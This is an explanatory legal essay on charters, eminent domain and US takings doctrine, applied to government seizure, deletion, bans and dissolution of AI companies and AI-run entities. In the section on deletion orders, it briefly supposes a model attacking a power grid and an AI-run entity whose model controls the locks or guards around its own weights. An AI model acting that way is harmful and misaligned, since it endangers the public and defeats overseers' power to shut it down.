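Unlike the Charles River company, the West River Bridge Company in Vermont had been promised a monopoly. Its 1795 charter gave it the only right to keep a bridge within four miles of the river's mouth for a hundred years. In 1842 Joseph Dix and fifty-four others asked a county court to make the bridge free, calling it a "sore grievance". An 1839 law allowed the court to take a company's franchise for a public road if the whole franchise was taken and paid for. Three commissioners awarded the company $4,000, to be paid by the town of Brattleboro, for its right to tolls, covered bridge, toll house, barn and about two acres of land.

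The company objected that the sum was grossly inadequate and that taking the franchise broke the charter. Its lawyer was Daniel Webster, who had also represented the Dartmouth trustees. According to the encyclopedia entry *West River Bridge Company v. Dix*, he argued that eminent domain, the government's power to take property for public use if it pays, had no place in a republic. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *West River Bridge Company v. Dix* (1848) that all property and contracts, including franchises, are subject to eminent domain. Vermont had therefore not broken the charter, which had always been subject to that power.

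The complaint about the price may have been fair. The charter had fifty-one years left. At 6 per cent interest, and without counting the land, $4,000 is what an income of about $250 a year would be worth over that period. The charter let judges lower the tolls only if profits averaged more than 12 per cent a year. If the bridge had cost more than about $2,100 and earned 12 per cent a year, it was worth more than the company received.

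After the decision, a state no longer needed a company's consent, so the company could not charge for it. That consent was a large part of what governments had paid for in 1833 and 1869. The state still had to pay for the property, but someone other than the company decided its value.

### What a legislature cannot sell

In 1867 Mississippi granted a twenty-five-year charter to a lottery called the "Mississippi Agricultural and Manufacturing Aid Society". The company paid the state $5,000 for a university, and then $1,000 a year plus half a per cent of its ticket receipts. In 1869 voters ratified a new state constitution that banned lotteries, including those the state had already authorised. In 1874 the attorney-general brought an action modelled on *quo warranto*, the procedure that had ended the Virginia Company. Unlike the Crown in 1624, the state conceded that the company had fully complied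 with its charter.

A federal judge in Louisiana had recently ruled for a lottery company in a similar case. According to Oxford University Press's *Louisiana State Lottery Co. v. Fitzpatrick*, he held that a state could not take away a company's vested rights even if the public had come to think its business immoral. But in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let Mississippi close its lottery without compensation.

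Waite accepted that a charter could contain a binding contract, but held that no legislature could bargain away its successors' power to protect public health and morals. He called the power of governing a trust, "no part of which can be granted away". A lottery charter gave its holder only a licence, which the state could withdraw even if the holder had paid for it.

Burke had also called political power a trust when he attacked the East India Company in 1783, but he thought the state had to prove serious abuse before taking it back. By Waite's reasoning, a company could never own the power to judge people or keep an army, so a state could take that power back without compensation, even from a company that had not abused it. This is an inference from a case about a lottery. Waite recognised one exception, which was that a state could give up part of its power to tax in return for something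 of value, and courts had enforced such bargains against states.

Waite admitted that nobody had managed to define the power to protect health and morals, though he thought lotteries were an easy case. In a later decision, by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an exclusive right to supply a city with gas was a contract that the state had to honour once the company had provided the service, although the state kept its power to protect the public. In a Kentucky case of 1897, the Court confirmed that a state could revoke a lottery grant at any time, and added that people who had made agreements with the lottery's owner could not use them to keep the lottery going.

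### Paying for the tolls as well as the lock

In 1888 Congress decided to acquire Lock and Dam No. 7 on the Monongahela River from the company that had built it. Pennsylvania had chartered the company in 1836 and let it charge tolls. Its seven locks opened the river to large steamboats all year, and boats eventually carried as much coal in a day as they once had in a year. The federal government had encouraged the company to build Lock No. 7. In 1881 Congress set aside $25,000 to improve the river, but would not release the money until the company undertook construction of the lock.

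Congress authorised the Secretary of War to pay up to $161,733.13 for the company's lock. If the company refused, a court would set the price, but Congress ordered it to ignore the right to collect tolls. The trial court followed that order and awarded $209,000. The company offered to prove that the lock was worth at least $450,000 with its tolls, but the court refused to hear the evidence.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this judgment in *Monongahela Navigation Company v. United States* (1893). Justice David Brewer held that Congress could choose what property to take, but courts had to decide what compensation was just. The owner was entitled to a full equivalent for what it lost, whatever the property was worth to the government. Since the company lost its tolls along with the lock, the government had to pay for both. Brewer pointed out that the government could charge the same tolls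 itself after the sale, so the franchise would keep its value even though the government argued that it owed nothing for it.

Brewer's ruling let Congress decide what to buy but not the most it would pay. In the Niger buyout six years later, Parliament decided both.

The Court ordered a new trial without setting a price, and it was far from certain that the company could justify $450,000. By the company's own account, Lock No. 7 had been earning only a little over $2,800 a year in tolls. At 6 per cent interest, that income for ever is worth about $47,000, less than a quarter of the award the company was appealing against. The $450,000 figure depended on new coal mines bringing much more traffic. Brewer wrote that value depended more on earnings than on the cost of construction, and a court that applied this test strictly might have awarded the company less.

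Brewer also stressed that the government was taking the lock for its own use. He accepted that Congress could have ordered the company to remove the lock as an obstruction, but left open whether the government would then have owed it anything.

### One bridge under three charters

Under these cases, the first thing to check is the wording of the original grant. A government can end a franchise without paying if it reserved the power to do so, if the term has run out, if the company has forfeited its charter, or if the franchise permits something that harms public health or morals. Otherwise it has to buy the franchise, though it can still allow competition that makes the franchise worthless unless the charter forbids this. If it also wants the company's land or buildings, it must pay for them unless the charter gives them to the state.

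Suppose a company built a toll bridge twenty-five years ago for $500,000. The company makes a profit of $60,000 a year and pays all of it out as dividends, and its charter bans rival bridges. Without tolls, the land and materials would sell for $150,000. The interest rate is 6 per cent. The state wants to own the bridge and let people cross it free.

| Terms of the charter | What the state does | What it pays |
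|---|---|---|
| No end date and no reserved power | Takes the bridge and the right to tolls by eminent domain | $1 million |
| No end date, but a reserved power of repeal | Ends the right to tolls, then buys the land and materials | $150,000 |
| A forty-year term, after which the state owns the bridge, and a right to buy it at cost after twenty-five years | Buys the bridge now, or waits fifteen years | $500,000 now, or nothing later |

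Under the first charter, the company owns an income of $60,000 a year forever, which is worth $1 million at 6 per cent. Under the second, it has no protected right to future tolls. If the state only wanted to stop the tolls, it could repeal the franchise and pay nothing, leaving the company with its bridge. Under the third, the company can expect only fifteen more years of tolls, worth about $583,000, and the purchase clause saves the state another $83,000.

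Small changes to a purchase clause can greatly change the price. The Monongahela company's charter originally let Pennsylvania buy the company's works for their cost plus 6 per cent interest, minus all the dividends the company had paid. With simple interest, that formula gives a price of zero for the bridge in the example, because the $1.5 million in dividends exceeds the $1.25 million of cost and interest. In 1839 Pennsylvania changed the price to the cost of construction and repairs plus 8 per cent interest a year. If this ended the deduction for dividends, the bridge would cost at least $1.5 million, and the state would do better to use eminent domain.

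The federal government had not offered to pay the price in the Monongahela charter, and Brewer held that it had not acquired Pennsylvania's rights. But he thought the price clause might still affect what the lock was worth. In the example, few buyers would pay $583,000 for a bridge that the state could take from them for $500,000.

### What is left of a charter today

In the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, Levy notes that the Court never overruled the principle that the Constitution protects a private corporation's charter. The principle now protects much less because most charters grant much less. Anyone can form a corporation by filing documents under a state's general incorporation law. The corporation can own property, make contracts and outlive its founders, and its stockholders are not normally liable for its debts. It receives no monopoly, right to collect tolls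 or power to govern.

States also reserve the power to change these laws. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, makes its corporation law part of every company's charter and lets the legislature amend or repeal that law "at the pleasure of the General Assembly". A Delaware company would therefore struggle to argue that a new rule about its legal form broke a contract.

Repealing that legal form would not give the state the company's assets. Waite made this distinction in the Ohio bridge case, and Story had argued that New Hampshire could not seize Dartmouth's funds, just as it could not take one person's property and give it to another. Under the old rule that Blackstone described, a dissolved corporation's land went back to whoever had granted it, and its debts disappeared. Modern statutes instead allow time to sell the property and pay the creditors, and the stockholders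 get whatever is left.

An AI-run entity with an ordinary corporate charter would be in the same position, since none of these rules depends on whether people or AI systems run the corporation. A state could probably revoke the charter without paying, but the entity's computers, cash and other property would still go to its creditors and owners. If the state also stopped them from using that property, modern takings law would determine whether the state owed them compensation.

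## Which ways of dismantling a company count as a taking

The US Supreme Court has never had a single test for when a government act becomes a taking. It developed several between 1887 and 2015, in disputes over breweries, coal, pesticides and raisins, and judges have now begun to apply them to AI. The tests mostly decide whether the owner or the taxpayer bears the loss. They seldom decide whether the government may act, because an owner can usually sue the United States for payment afterwards.

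### Harmful uses and wartime destruction

In 1877 Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas. Four years later the state banned brewing. The property was worth $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for any other purpose, but in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that a state does not take property when it forbids a use that it has validly declared harmful to public health, morals or safety, since the owner keeps the property and can use it for something else. Officials could even destroy property used to break such a law. The Court had let Mississippi close a lottery without paying seven years earlier, but the lottery company lost only a licence, while Mugler lost at least three-quarters of the value of a building he had put up legally.

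*Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922) limited how far a state could regulate property without paying the owner. The coal company had sold the surface of some land in 1878 but kept the right to mine underneath, and the buyer had accepted the risk. In 1921 Pennsylvania banned mining that would make houses sink. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that no government could pay for every loss of value its laws caused, but held that a regulation that "goes too far" is a taking, without explaining how far that was. He thought this one did because the company could no longer mine its coal profitably. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing as Harlan had that the state was only stopping a dangerous use.

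In December 1941 the US Army blew up oil companies' terminals in Manila as Japanese troops approached. The government later paid for the fuel and vehicles but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the government did not have to pay for the terminals, because the Army had destroyed them to keep them from the enemy and not to use them itself. The dissenters thought the public should pay for destruction that benefited it.

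### Three factors and two firmer rules

New York City refused to let the Penn Central company build an office tower of more than fifty storeys on top of Grand Central Terminal, a protected landmark. In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the Supreme Court said that courts judging such rules should consider how much value the owner lost, how badly the rule upset the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. An action that resembles an ordinary seizure of land is more likely to be a taking than a general rule is, although Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, calls the meaning of this last factor "often mysterious". Penn Central lost because it could still earn a reasonable return from the station, and because the Court measured its loss against the whole site, not just the airspace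 above it.

The outcome of a case can depend on what the court counts as the whole property. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld another Pennsylvania law that protected buildings from mining. The companies had to leave 27 million tons of coal in the ground, but this was less than 2 per cent of what they had, so the Court found no taking.

Suppose a freight business is worth $100 million, and the AI model that sets its prices and chooses its contracts accounts for $25 million of that. If people can take over the model's work, a law that makes the model worthless destroys all of the model's value but only a quarter of the business's. A loss of a quarter is probably too small to count as a regulatory taking. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most takings claims against the United States, said it knew of no court that had found a regulatory taking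 when the loss was below half. A laboratory that owns little besides its model would have a much stronger claim, as would a freight business that could not run without its model.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) extended the protection to trade secrets, information that is valuable because competitors do not know it. Pesticide makers had to give the government test data before they could sell a product, and Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data. The Supreme Court held that the government could owe Monsanto compensation if it used data submitted between 1972 and 1978 to approve competitors' products, because the law in those years had promised secrecy. The government owed nothing for data submitted before that promise, or after 1978, when the law told companies how the government might use their data.

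David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront plots in South Carolina, and two years later the state banned him from building on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, and that judges need not weigh any other factors. The state could avoid paying only if property or nuisance law already prohibited the use, so it was not enough to declare houses on the beach harmful, as Kansas had done with beer.

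AI models are not land, however, and Justice Antonin Scalia treated movable property differently. He wrote that its owners should know that a new regulation might make it worthless, at least if they could profit from it only by selling it or manufacturing it for sale. That remark was not necessary to the decision, and courts still disagree about how much weight to give it.

The government must pay for movable property that it takes outright. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court reviewed a scheme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent in one year and 30 per cent in the next. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the government had to pay for the raisins, just as it would for a car or a home. He accepted that a limit on production might have cost growers the same amount without being an appropriation. On this reasoning, a government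 must pay if it takes half of a company's computer chips, but probably not if it only forbids the company to use them.

### Penalties need no payment

A government does not have to pay for property that it takes as a penalty. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996) the state kept a couple's car because the husband had used it to meet a prostitute. His wife had not known, but the Supreme Court held that Michigan owed her nothing for her share. But in 2000 Congress gave innocent owners a defence in most federal civil forfeitures, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines also limits what the government can take.

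Courts can also dissolve a corporation for breaking the law. Delaware's Court of Chancery, for example, can revoke a charter that a company has abused, much as the Court of King's Bench ended the Virginia Company in 1624. The stockholders get no compensation for the charter, but they keep their claim to the company's remaining assets.

An order to destroy an AI model can also be a remedy for illegal conduct. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete facial recognition models trained on customers' pictures, allegedly without proper consent. Everalbum settled, so no court considered whether the company was entitled to compensation.

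Proving a crime may be harder when the defendant is an AI-run entity. American courts usually convict a corporation because an employee or agent committed the crime, and it is unclear whether a decision by an AI system would count. A civil penalty for breaking a safety rule avoids this difficulty if the rule applies regardless of intent.

### Eight measures against an AI-run entity

The table assumes that the entity is solvent, has ordinary owners and has not broken the law. None of the tests depends on whether people or AI systems make a business's decisions, so the answers apply equally to AI companies and AI-run entities. Most of the answers are inferences from cases about other kinds of property.

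| Measure | Would the government have to pay? | Best argument against this answer | How settled is the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing shares | Yes | The owners of a heavily regulated business accept the risk of a government takeover | Well settled |
| Seizing model weights | Yes, if they are a trade secret | The entity may still have its own copy | Settled for trade secrets, untested for weights |
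| Compelling disclosure | Probably not if only regulators see the information; possibly if the public does | A company that enters a market after the rule exists has accepted it | Unsettled |
| Ordering weights deleted | No in a real emergency; otherwise uncertain | The owner loses everything, whatever the reason | Unsettled |
| Barring training or deployment | Usually not | The owners invested while the activity was legal | Fairly settled for future models, less so for existing ones |
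| Capping computing power | Usually not | A very low cap could make a data centre almost worthless | Fairly settled |
| Forcing a sale of divisions | Usually not, because the owners keep the proceeds | A short deadline and few permitted buyers can force a very low price | Well settled in competition law, less so elsewhere |
| Dissolving the entity | Not for the charter, but yes for any assets the state keeps | Breaking up a working business destroys value | Fairly settled |

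### Seizing shares or weights

An order that transfers shares to the government is an appropriation like the one in *Horne*. The best counterargument comes from banking. After federal officials closed Golden Pacific National Bank in 1985, its owner sued for compensation, and the Federal Circuit ruled in 1994 that there had been no taking. People who invest in banks know that regulators can close a bank they consider insolvent. If AI companies needed a licence to operate, their investors would also have fair warning of government intervention. But officials who close an insolvent bank use its assets to pay depositors and other creditors, which does not justify the government keeping the shares of a solvent company.

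A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. According to Musser, AI companies protect them mainly as trade secrets because other intellectual property law fits them badly. Copyright requires a human author, whereas a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents cover only inventions that an applicant can define precisely and are not just abstract ideas, but much of the progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and practical know-how. Trade secret law covers all of these, but only until the secret becomes public.

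Unlike raisins, weights can be copied, so the government could take a copy and leave the company with a working model. The company would still lose its power to exclude others, which the Supreme Court treated in *Monsanto* as the central feature of a trade secret. If the government kept the weights to itself, the company would lose much less than if a competitor obtained them, so it would probably be owed less compensation but still have a claim.

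Seizure also needs legal authority, which an offer to pay the owners does not supply. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court blocked President Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it.

### Compelling disclosure: xAI v. Bonta

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including where the data came from, how much there is and how the developer cleaned it. It covers models released since January 2022. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day, xAI published a short disclosure that it said revealed no secrets.

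xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes two separate takings arguments. The first is that publication destroys a trade secret entirely, so no weighing of factors is necessary. The company relied on *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), in which suppliers had legal claims on unfinished navy boats. The government took over the boats, which made the claims unenforceable, and the Supreme Court held that it had to pay the suppliers for them.

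xAI argued in the alternative that all three *Penn Central* factors favoured it. It said it had begun investing in its data in early 2023, a year before a legislator introduced the bill. It also said disclosure would let competitors copy its methods and would do little for consumers, who care how well a model works. xAI reserved the right to ask the Supreme Court to overrule *Penn Central*.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes his conclusion that xAI was unlikely to win its takings claim "based on the Complaint as pled". According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret in theory. But xAI had written mostly about the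 AI industry in general and had not said that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. It had also acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap.

The court ruled on xAI's evidence and did not decide whether California would have to pay if the law forced a company to publish a genuine secret. xAI could still win with more specific facts.

xAI would also have to explain why its competitors managed to comply. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries. If California accepts those summaries, xAI must show that a similar one would cost it more than it cost them. Sokhansanj thinks the law's retroactive reach helps xAI more, because a developer that trained a model in 2023 could not have known about a disclosure rule the state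 adopted in 2024.

A court might divide xAI's claim by date, as in *Monsanto*. The claim is strongest for data that xAI assembled before California adopted the law in September 2024. For later models, xAI knew the rule and chose to offer them to Californians anyway, like a pesticide maker submitting data after 1978. *Horne* gives xAI a partial answer. The government argued in that case that growers could avoid the scheme by not selling raisins. Roberts replied that selling a harmless product is not a special benefit that the government can make people give up property to obtain, and he distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. How well this answer works for xAI may depend on whether judges consider AI harmless or dangerous.

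According to Musser, only one court has ever struck down an entire law for taking trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought publication destroyed the whole of a property right, which was enough by itself to make the law a taking. The other thought this total-loss rule applied only to land, but that the law failed the *Penn Central* test.

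Massachusetts had given the tobacco companies no way to claim compensation, and xAI made the same complaint about California. The Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts should not block a taking if the owner can obtain compensation afterwards, so xAI has a weaker case for stopping the law if it can sue California for money.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November 2026. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. xAI was still pressing its takings claim, and California's lawyers were still answering that it had not identified a specific secret. Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case, and the law remains in force.

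States can avoid much of this dispute by letting companies withhold their secrets from the public. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety information but lets them redact trade secrets. This gives the companies fewer grounds to sue, though the public learns less.

### Ordering a model deleted

Deletion is the hardest measure to classify, because the owner loses everything even though the government acquires nothing. *Mugler* favours the government if a legislature has validly banned the model. So does *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down red cedars that carried a disease of apple trees, without paying for the cedars' value. The cedars' owners had done nothing wrong, but the state could choose to save the more valuable orchards.

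More recent cases concern bump stocks, attachments that let a rifle fire much faster. In 2018 a federal agency decided that they were machine guns and ordered owners to destroy them or hand them in. The Federal Circuit held in 2021 that this was not a taking, because Congress had already banned machine guns and let the agency interpret the ban. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that bump stocks were not machine guns, which undermines that reasoning. A federal appeals court relied on different grounds in 2020 when it held, by two votes to one, that Maryland's own ban was not a taking. It reasoned that Maryland had not appropriated the devices, because owners did not have to give them to the state, and that the total-loss rule in *Lucas* did not cover movable property.

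*Armstrong* is the best precedent for an owner ordered to delete a model, because the suppliers in that case had something valuable before the government acted and nothing afterwards. But the government there gained boats free of the suppliers' claims. An agency that orders deletion gains only safety, so its position is closer to that of Virginia or the Army in Manila.

An emergency is a separate ground for refusing payment, and Musser suggests that the government could rely on it for some AI rules, but it has limits. In 2008 the Forest Service deliberately burned a timber company's trees while fighting a wildfire in California. The government asked the courts to dismiss the company's claim, but the Federal Circuit refused in *TrinCo Investment v. United States* (2013). Officials had to show that the emergency was real, that the danger was imminent and that burning the trees was necessary.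 In 2024 Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote that the Supreme Court had still not decided whether the government can always refuse to pay for property it had to destroy.

If that test were applied to AI, timing and alternatives would matter. The government would have a strong defence if it deleted a model that was attacking a power grid. Its defence would be weaker if the weights were on a disconnected computer in a locked room and officials had spent two months considering what to do, because it would have to explain why it could not leave the weights there. That may be easier to explain for an AI-run entity if the model controls the locks or the guards.

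### Bans, pauses and caps

A ban on training future models takes nothing that exists yet, and companies rarely have a right to keep the law unchanged. A ban on deploying an existing model is more costly for its owner, but *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) weighs against finding a taking. Federal law prohibited dealers from selling eagle feathers, even those acquired legally before the ban. The Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the dealers could keep the feathers and charge people to see them. A company that may not deploy its model can also keep the weights, and it may be able to use them for research or sell them abroad. If the ban covers those uses too, its effect is close to that of deletion.

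Temporary bans are easier to defend. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, because the land would regain its value when the halt ended. Judges had to weigh the *Penn Central* factors instead. An AI model may lose most of its value in 32 months as competitors build better ones, so its owner could argue that a long pause is permanent in effect.

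Caps on computing power resemble the production limits that Roberts distinguished from the seizure of raisins. The owner keeps all the chips and can sell any it is not allowed to use. A data centre includes land and buildings, so a total ban on operating one could in theory meet the *Lucas* test. A cap on training AI would not meet it as long as the owner could rent out the machines for other work.

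### Forced sales and dissolution

Courts have often ordered companies to sell divisions after finding that they broke competition law. Congress can also require a sale when nobody has broken the law. In 1935 it ordered the break-up of large electricity and gas groups, and one of them, the North American Company, claimed that this violated the Fifth Amendment. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 1946. The company did not have to sell the shares it held at a bad price, because it could distribute them to its own stockholders.

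A 2024 law gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, the harsher choice of selling the video app or losing access to American app stores. TikTok argued that a sale was impossible, partly because China would not allow the export of its recommendation algorithm, and that the law would therefore destroy its American business. A federal appeals court answered in December 2024 that ByteDance could still sell all or part of TikTok, and that the American government was not responsible for China's export rules. On this reasoning, a forced sale is not a taking if the owner has a realistic chance to sell for more than nothing. If the government were the only permitted buyer and set the price, a court would probably treat the sale as an appropriation.

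Dissolving an entity that has not broken the law raises a similar problem. Even if the state owes nothing for the charter, a working business is often worth more than its separate assets, and the owners could argue that the state has taken the difference. The state's best reply is that the owners could buy the assets and carry on the business in another legal form. That reply fails if the state also forbids them to let AI systems run the business, and their claim would then depend on the uncertain rules about bans.

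### The bills of December 2026

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills before Congress would let the federal government block dangerous AI models. All three concern AI companies run by people. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but it would give a new regulator the power to stop dangerous models.

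The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much the company puts into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Most measures would start after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately.

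None of these powers would transfer a company's shares or weights to the government, so the owners would have to argue that a rule went too far. The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act would be the easiest to defend. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes it as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which is close to what the government had to prove in *TrinCo*. Limits on improvement would affect companies that pose no immediate danger, but they resemble the production limits the Court mentioned in *Horne*.

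Neither that announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions compensation for companies. Even if the final laws don't mention it either, owners will be able to claim it. Since 1887 the Tucker Act has let people sue the United States for money that the Constitution requires it to pay. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court refused to block the pesticide law because the company could sue under that Act.

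Congress could still make such claims easier to handle. In *Monsanto* the Court also accepted a requirement that pesticide companies first take disputes over the value of their data to arbitration. Musser recommends something similar for laws that make AI companies disclose trade secrets. Arbitration would make judges less likely to strike down a whole law for offering no compensation, or to question the amount an arbitrator chose. The same procedure could work for deletion orders, where officials may have to act within hours but the parties could spend years arguing about what the model was worth.

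## How a court would set the price

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" but gives no formula. American judges have worked out rules case by case, mostly in disputes over land, and would have to adapt them to AI. Courts start with what a buyer would have paid for the property, then leave out any value they think the public should not have to pay for.

### What the owner lost

In the early twentieth century Boston laid out a public street across a small plot owned by the city's Chamber of Commerce. A wharf company already had a right of way over the plot, and rights to light and air that left the plot almost useless for building. A bank held a mortgage on it. The three jointly claimed $60,000, the plot's value without any restrictions, while the city thought $5,000 was enough. In the US Supreme Court's *Boston Chamber of Commerce v. City of Boston* (1910), Justice Oliver Wendell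 Holmes agreed with the city, writing that the question was "what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained". The Chamber had never owned an unrestricted plot, and the wharf company lost nothing when the public gained a right of way like its own.

The Hudson's Bay Company could ask for more in 1869 because Canada badly needed its land. An American court setting the price of a dangerous AI model would ignore the government's need for it. The court would also ignore how much safer the public might feel once the government controlled the model, because the owner never had that safety to sell.

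### What a buyer would have paid

The US Supreme Court's *Olson v. United States* (1934) concerned land around Lake of the Woods, on the Canadian border. Since 1898, dams in Canada had raised the lake and sometimes flooded the shore without the owners' permission. When the United States acquired the right to flood the Minnesota side, the owners wanted a price that reflected the land's value as a reservoir. They offered to prove that the stored water could generate extra power worth more than $1 million a year.

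The Court held that the jury should value the land mainly for farming. The past flooding showed that the land could hold water, but because it was a trespass, it did not add to the land's market value. No private buyer could have assembled the reservoir either, because that would have meant buying rights from more than a thousand landowners in two countries, as well as from governments and Indigenous communities. Under the general rule Justice Pierce Butler set out, the owner receives the market value on the date of the taking, whether that is more or less than the owner invested. A profitable future use counts only if it is likely enough to affect what buyers would pay.

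In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the US Supreme Court described market value as what a willing buyer would pay in cash to a willing seller. It admitted that for property that seldom changes hands, this is at best an informed guess. The price can also be very low. In *Roberts v. New York City* (1935), the Court let the city value a railway spur as scrap and pay nothing for its franchise, whereas in 1893 Congress had to pay for a river company's right to charge tolls as well as for its lock.

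### Demand that the government creates

In March 1942 a man named Cors bought a worn-out tug from the Coast Guard for $2,875. He spent another $5,700 on repairs and did some of the work himself. Seven months later the government took the tug back to heat fuel oil for warships. It offered him $9,000, and he asked for $20,000. A lower court found that the tug was worth $15,500 on the open market. It attributed $5,000 of that to wartime traffic in New York harbour and the government's need for ships.

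In the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Cors* (1949), Justice William O. Douglas held that the government did not have to pay for any increase in price caused by its own urgent demand, which he called "hold-up value". It still had to pay Cors for any increase due to his repairs or a general rise in prices. The lower court had not separated these causes, so the Supreme Court sent the case back.

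The same difficulty would arise if the government requisitioned AI chips during a crisis. The price would reflect private companies' demand for chips but not the government's emergency demand. The two sides would need to estimate what chips would have cost if the government had not been buying them.

### Paying for a working business

The Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha in November 1942 and kept it until March 1946. Most of the 180 employees stayed, as did one of the three brothers who ran the family company. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its regular customers. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent, plus about $46,000 for damage to the plant, but the trial judge would not let the jurors consider the loss of customers.

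*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) concerned a laundry that the Army had temporarily taken over. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the government also had to pay for the temporary loss of any going-concern value, which is what a working business is worth beyond its separate assets. A government that takes only a company's premises normally owes nothing for going-concern value, because the owner can move the business elsewhere. But when it takes over a utility and keeps running it, the owner has no business left to move. Justice Felix Frankfurter thought the laundry was in much the same position. The dissenters objected that the Army had washed soldiers' clothes and never used the customer lists.

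Frankfurter limited the payment to value that could pass to a new owner, and required "solid evidence" that a buyer would pay for it. One method is to look for profits above a normal return on the physical assets. The laundry earned about $39,400 a year, a 6 per cent return on the roughly $650,000 at which it valued its physical property. If 6 per cent was normal, there was almost no excess to pay for. One of the government's experts valued the same property at $455,000. A normal return would then have been $27,300, leaving an excess of about $12,000 a year. An owner who exaggerates the value of the physical property therefore weakens the claim for the business.

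### Value that depends on permission

A family of Arizona ranchers owned 1,280 acres and grazed cattle on another 31,461 acres of federal land under permits that the government could revoke. The government took 920 acres of the ranchers' own land for a dam project. The ranchers argued that a buyer would have paid more for those acres because of the grazing next to them. The trial judge let the jury count this extra value, as long as it also considered the risk that the government might revoke the permits.

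In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the jury should not have counted the value that federal grazing permits added to a ranch. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the government need not pay for value it had created, or could have destroyed without using eminent domain. He warned against taking this principle to its logical conclusion, since the government must pay the full value of a plot near a post office even though it built the post office. Justice Lewis Powell objected in dissent that the government had not revoked the permits and that most of the grazing land would not be flooded.

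The Court was more generous to a tenant in a case it decided the same day. A law-journal commentary, also called *United States v. Fuller*, explains that the government had to value the tenant's buildings based on their useful life, even if they would outlast the lease.

### An AI-run freight business

Suppose an AI-run freight business has shares worth $100 million, and the government takes it over to shut it down. The table divides the market value by source. The amounts are invented, and the answers are inferences from cases about other property.

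| Source of the value | Amount | Would the government pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful work for private customers | $55 million | Yes |
| Illegal price-fixing with competitors | $10 million | No |
| Routes that need a federal permit, which officials can revoke at any time | $15 million | Probably not |
| The Army's emergency demand for lorries | $8 million | No |
| Engineers who would leave under any new owner | $12 million | No |

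On these figures the owners would receive $55 million. Each deduction gives them something to dispute.

*Olson* supports excluding the profits of price-fixing, though the trespassers in that case were not the owners who wanted compensation. A simpler reason to exclude them is that an informed buyer would not pay for profits it would have to give up. It may be harder to decide whether the conduct was illegal. American law generally punishes price-fixing only if competitors agreed to it, and pricing software may learn to keep prices high without any agreement.

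How much the permit adds to the price depends largely on who issued it and on what terms. *Fuller* concerned permits to use the federal government's own land, which by law created no property rights. A fixed contract with a federal agency, by contrast, gives the business a legal right to the money it would earn during the term. In *Fuller* the Court also repeated an earlier ruling that the United States cannot pay less on the ground that a state could have reduced the property's value. A court might therefore include the full value of a California permit in what the federal government owes.

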